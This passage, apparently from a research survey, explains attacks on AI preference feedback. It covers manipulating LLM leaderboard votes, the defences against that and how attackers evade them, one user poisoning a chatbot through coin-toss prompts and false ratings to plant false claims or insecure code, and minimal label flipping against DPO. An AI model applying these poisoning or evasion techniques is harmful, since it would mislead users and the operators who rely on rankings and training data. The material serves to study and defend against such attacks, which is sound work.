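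Attackers can also choose questions that favor the target model and then vote honestly on the answers. Adding votes on questions in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and adding votes on questions in Croatian moved another from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 such votes changed some models' ranks. Combining copies with selected questions raised one model by 45 places.

These methods lie outside the theory of reward poisoning, which assumes that somebody falsifies feedback, so a test for dishonest votes would not detect them. The office would face the same problem if a colleague who liked B had the assistant ask for ratings only on days when B had its best dish.

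### Why the price rises with the number of votes

An attacker can steer UCB or a dueling learner such as RUCB with an amount of false feedback that grows no faster than log T. But the number of false votes needed to manipulate the ranking grows in proportion to the number of honest ones. Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter of its size to double and found that changing the same share of votes always gave about the same gain.

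When a model's score is a simple average, an attacker needs more votes to shift it if more honest votes have already been counted. A model that has won 60 of 100 duels needs 25 extra wins to raise its win rate to 68 per cent. If it has won 600 of 1,000, it needs 250. The attackers in these studies arrive after the honest votes and have to outweigh them, as would someone who starts attacking the lunch assistant after 10,000 honest days.

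Unlike a bandit, the ranking site also keeps showing every model, however poor it looks, so it continues to receive honest votes on all of them. It can do this because its purpose is to measure the models. To do the same, the lunch assistant would have to keep sending people to bad restaurants. But the site shows new models more often, so an attacker has to view fewer pairs to promote one.

LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes. If the number of votes needed grows in proportion to the total, a gain of two or three places that took 2,000 votes in the smaller dataset Fleisig and colleagues tested would take about 100,000 in the main ranking. LMArena's coding and search rankings are closer in size to that dataset.

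### What the defences changed

Huang and colleagues add up an attacker's expenses as

(number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of actions × price of an action) + cost of the classifier.

Without defences, only the last term matters, and they estimate it at $440 for 200 questions. If each account were limited to 100 pairs, an attacker would need 2,060 accounts to move a model from fifth place to first. Requiring a phone number or an existing profile to log in would then make each account more expensive.

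The site could also reject repeated questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that training a classifier for each new question costs $2.20, or about $453,000 for 206,000 pairs. But this estimate assumes that a classifier works only on the questions used to train it. Min and colleagues' classifier identified the right model out of 25 about 79 per cent of the time on questions outside its training data, so an attacker could probably avoid most of that expense.

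Checking how each account votes is less reliable. Huang and colleagues compare an account's votes with those of ordinary users. This catches an attacker who votes at random on pairs that don't include the target, but does not detect one who follows the published ranking on those pairs. The site could publish a slightly false ranking to expose anyone who copies it, but this would also mislead honest readers.

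Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- Suspending accounts that give the same response 100 times in a row, including abstentions, removed 80 per cent of the gain from the simplest attack. Varying the responses gets round it.
- The test of Huang and colleagues caught the attacker who used all past votes. When about 20 per cent of that attacker's votes were ordinary ones, the detection rate fell to 20 per cent and the attack lost less than 15 per cent of its gain.
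- Discarding any vote for a model that past scores gave less than a 30 per cent chance of winning reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. It would also discard the honest votes of people with unusual tastes.

Fleisig and colleagues counter copied models by giving less weight to wins by models that do badly overall. This reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. They suggest countering selected questions by grouping questions by language or subject and giving each group equal weight, but they did not test this.

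### One user's ratings of a language model

Many companies let people mark a chatbot's answers as good or bad and use these ratings to train later versions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what one user could do with these ratings. The user can't write the model's answers, only ask questions and rate the replies, so they ask the model to toss a coin. On heads it must say that a "wag" is an African animal that likes apples, and on tails that no such species exists. The user then marks the false answer as good and the true one as bad.

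The coin toss matters because ratings have the most effect when the model is about equally likely to give either answer. If the model always gave the false answer when told to, approving that answer would teach it little.

Hillel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset standing in for ordinary users. Before training, the model chose the false statement about wags in 5 per cent of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker had also included the question "What is a wag?" in the coin-toss request. For invented financial news, the figure rose from 34 to 81 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that score would not notice the attack.

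The effect depended heavily on the task. When people asked what a wag was, the model mostly gave its original answer, repeating the false claim only 16 per cent of the time even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false. Insecure code was much easier to promote. After 200 false ratings, 60 per cent of the model's programs for one kind of task left out a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new claim.

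The training method mattered too. The results above are for KTO, which learns from ratings of single answers. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false statement in 11 per cent of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 5 per cent of open answers. These rates are far below the 51 and 65 per cent found with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. Some bandit attacks provably work on any learner with low regret, but this attacker has no similar guarantee if they guess the training method wrong.

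Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the invented news 73 per cent of the time. The ordinary ratings were about other subjects, and hardly anyone except the attacker had rated answers about the invented story. On the ranking site, honest votes dilute false ones because both concern the same models.

Like a bandit, a chatbot trained on ratings gets feedback only on the answers it gives. But its users choose the questions, and Hillel and colleagues trained the model once, on a fixed set of ratings. They did not test what would happen once honest users saw the false answers and could mark them as bad. They also used none of the filters a company might apply, such as a limit on ratings per account.

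### Flipping stored comparisons

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who has access to a stored set of comparisons and wants to change the trained system by reversing as few of them as possible. They study a simplified form of DPO that represents each answer by a fixed list of features and learns only the weights θ.

Suppose Δ is the difference between the features of two answers, o is 1 if people preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and β is a setting of the training method. Training adjusts the weights until the gradient, which is the sum of the pulls from all the comparisons and a term that keeps the weights near their starting point, is zero. Yang and colleagues prove that reversing one label changes this gradient by

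o × β × Δ.

Reversing a label changes its pull on the weights by the same amount, whatever the current weights are. The better the weights already fit a label, the less strongly it pulls on them, but the reversed label then pulls more strongly by the same amount.

The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient g at the weights they want the learner to reach, then look for a set of labels that would change the gradient by −g if flipped. If every feature vector has length at most 1, each flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attack needs at least (length of g)/(2β) flips. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues give a slow method that aims for the fewest flips and a fast one that adds the label that looks most useful at each step.

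Yang and colleagues tried both methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In a set of 50 comparisons, both reached the target by flipping 7 labels, and the faster one took about 1/7,000 of a second. In a set of 401, reaching the target took 10 flips, or 2.5 per cent of the labels. The experiments test whether the methods can find a hidden set of flips. Yang and colleagues first picked labels at random, then defined the target as whatever flipping them would produce, so each target was reachable by design. The results are therefore little guide to how many labels a real attacker would need to flip.

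The theory also shows when a small number of flips cannot work. If B is the length of the largest single change and μ the greatest similarity between the directions of any two changes, K flips can shift the gradient by at most

B × √(K + μK(K − 1)).

In a random set of 401 comparisons, μ was 0.81, so ten flips together could achieve at most 9.1 times as much as the strongest single flip. In a set chosen for variety, μ was 0.26 and the limit was 5.8 times. Varied comparisons therefore limit what an attacker can do with a few flips, much as the shared menus limited which venues an attacker could promote. But varied comparisons also made it easier for the fast method to find the right labels when a solution existed.

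This attacker needs access to every stored comparison, the features and the training method, which is far more than a voter or a chatbot user has. The learner is also less like a bandit, because it collects no new feedback. The most similar bandit attack is Liu and Shroff's attack on a stored batch of ratings. Yang and colleagues did not train a language model. In an ordinary language model, the features change during training, so flipping a comparison would no longer have a constant effect.

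### Evidence from systems in use

None of these studies reports anyone manipulating a working bandit preference learner. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's developers told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate their ranking. The site already had bot detection and limits on each user's activity, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. The developers' statement is weak evidence that nobody had tried, since an attacker who voted in line with the published ranking on most pairs would have looked like an ordinary voter.

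Click fraud and fake reviews are the nearest commercial equivalents. Gupta and colleagues use click fraud to motivate their work, and Zeng and colleagues use fake reviews, but neither group measured how such fraud affects a bandit in use. Users did steer Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was a working system, but it learned from what people wrote and not from ratings.

Elections provide better evidence on the Borda count. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on Kiribati, a Pacific island state that has used the Borda count for some elections, where ranking candidates insincerely and nominating extra candidates both worked. Nauru gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, and the same tactics seem to have been far less effective there. Fleisig and colleagues based their defence against copied models on Nauru's rule. They had to adapt it because voters in Nauru rank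 all the candidates, while a visitor to the ranking site compares only two models at a time.
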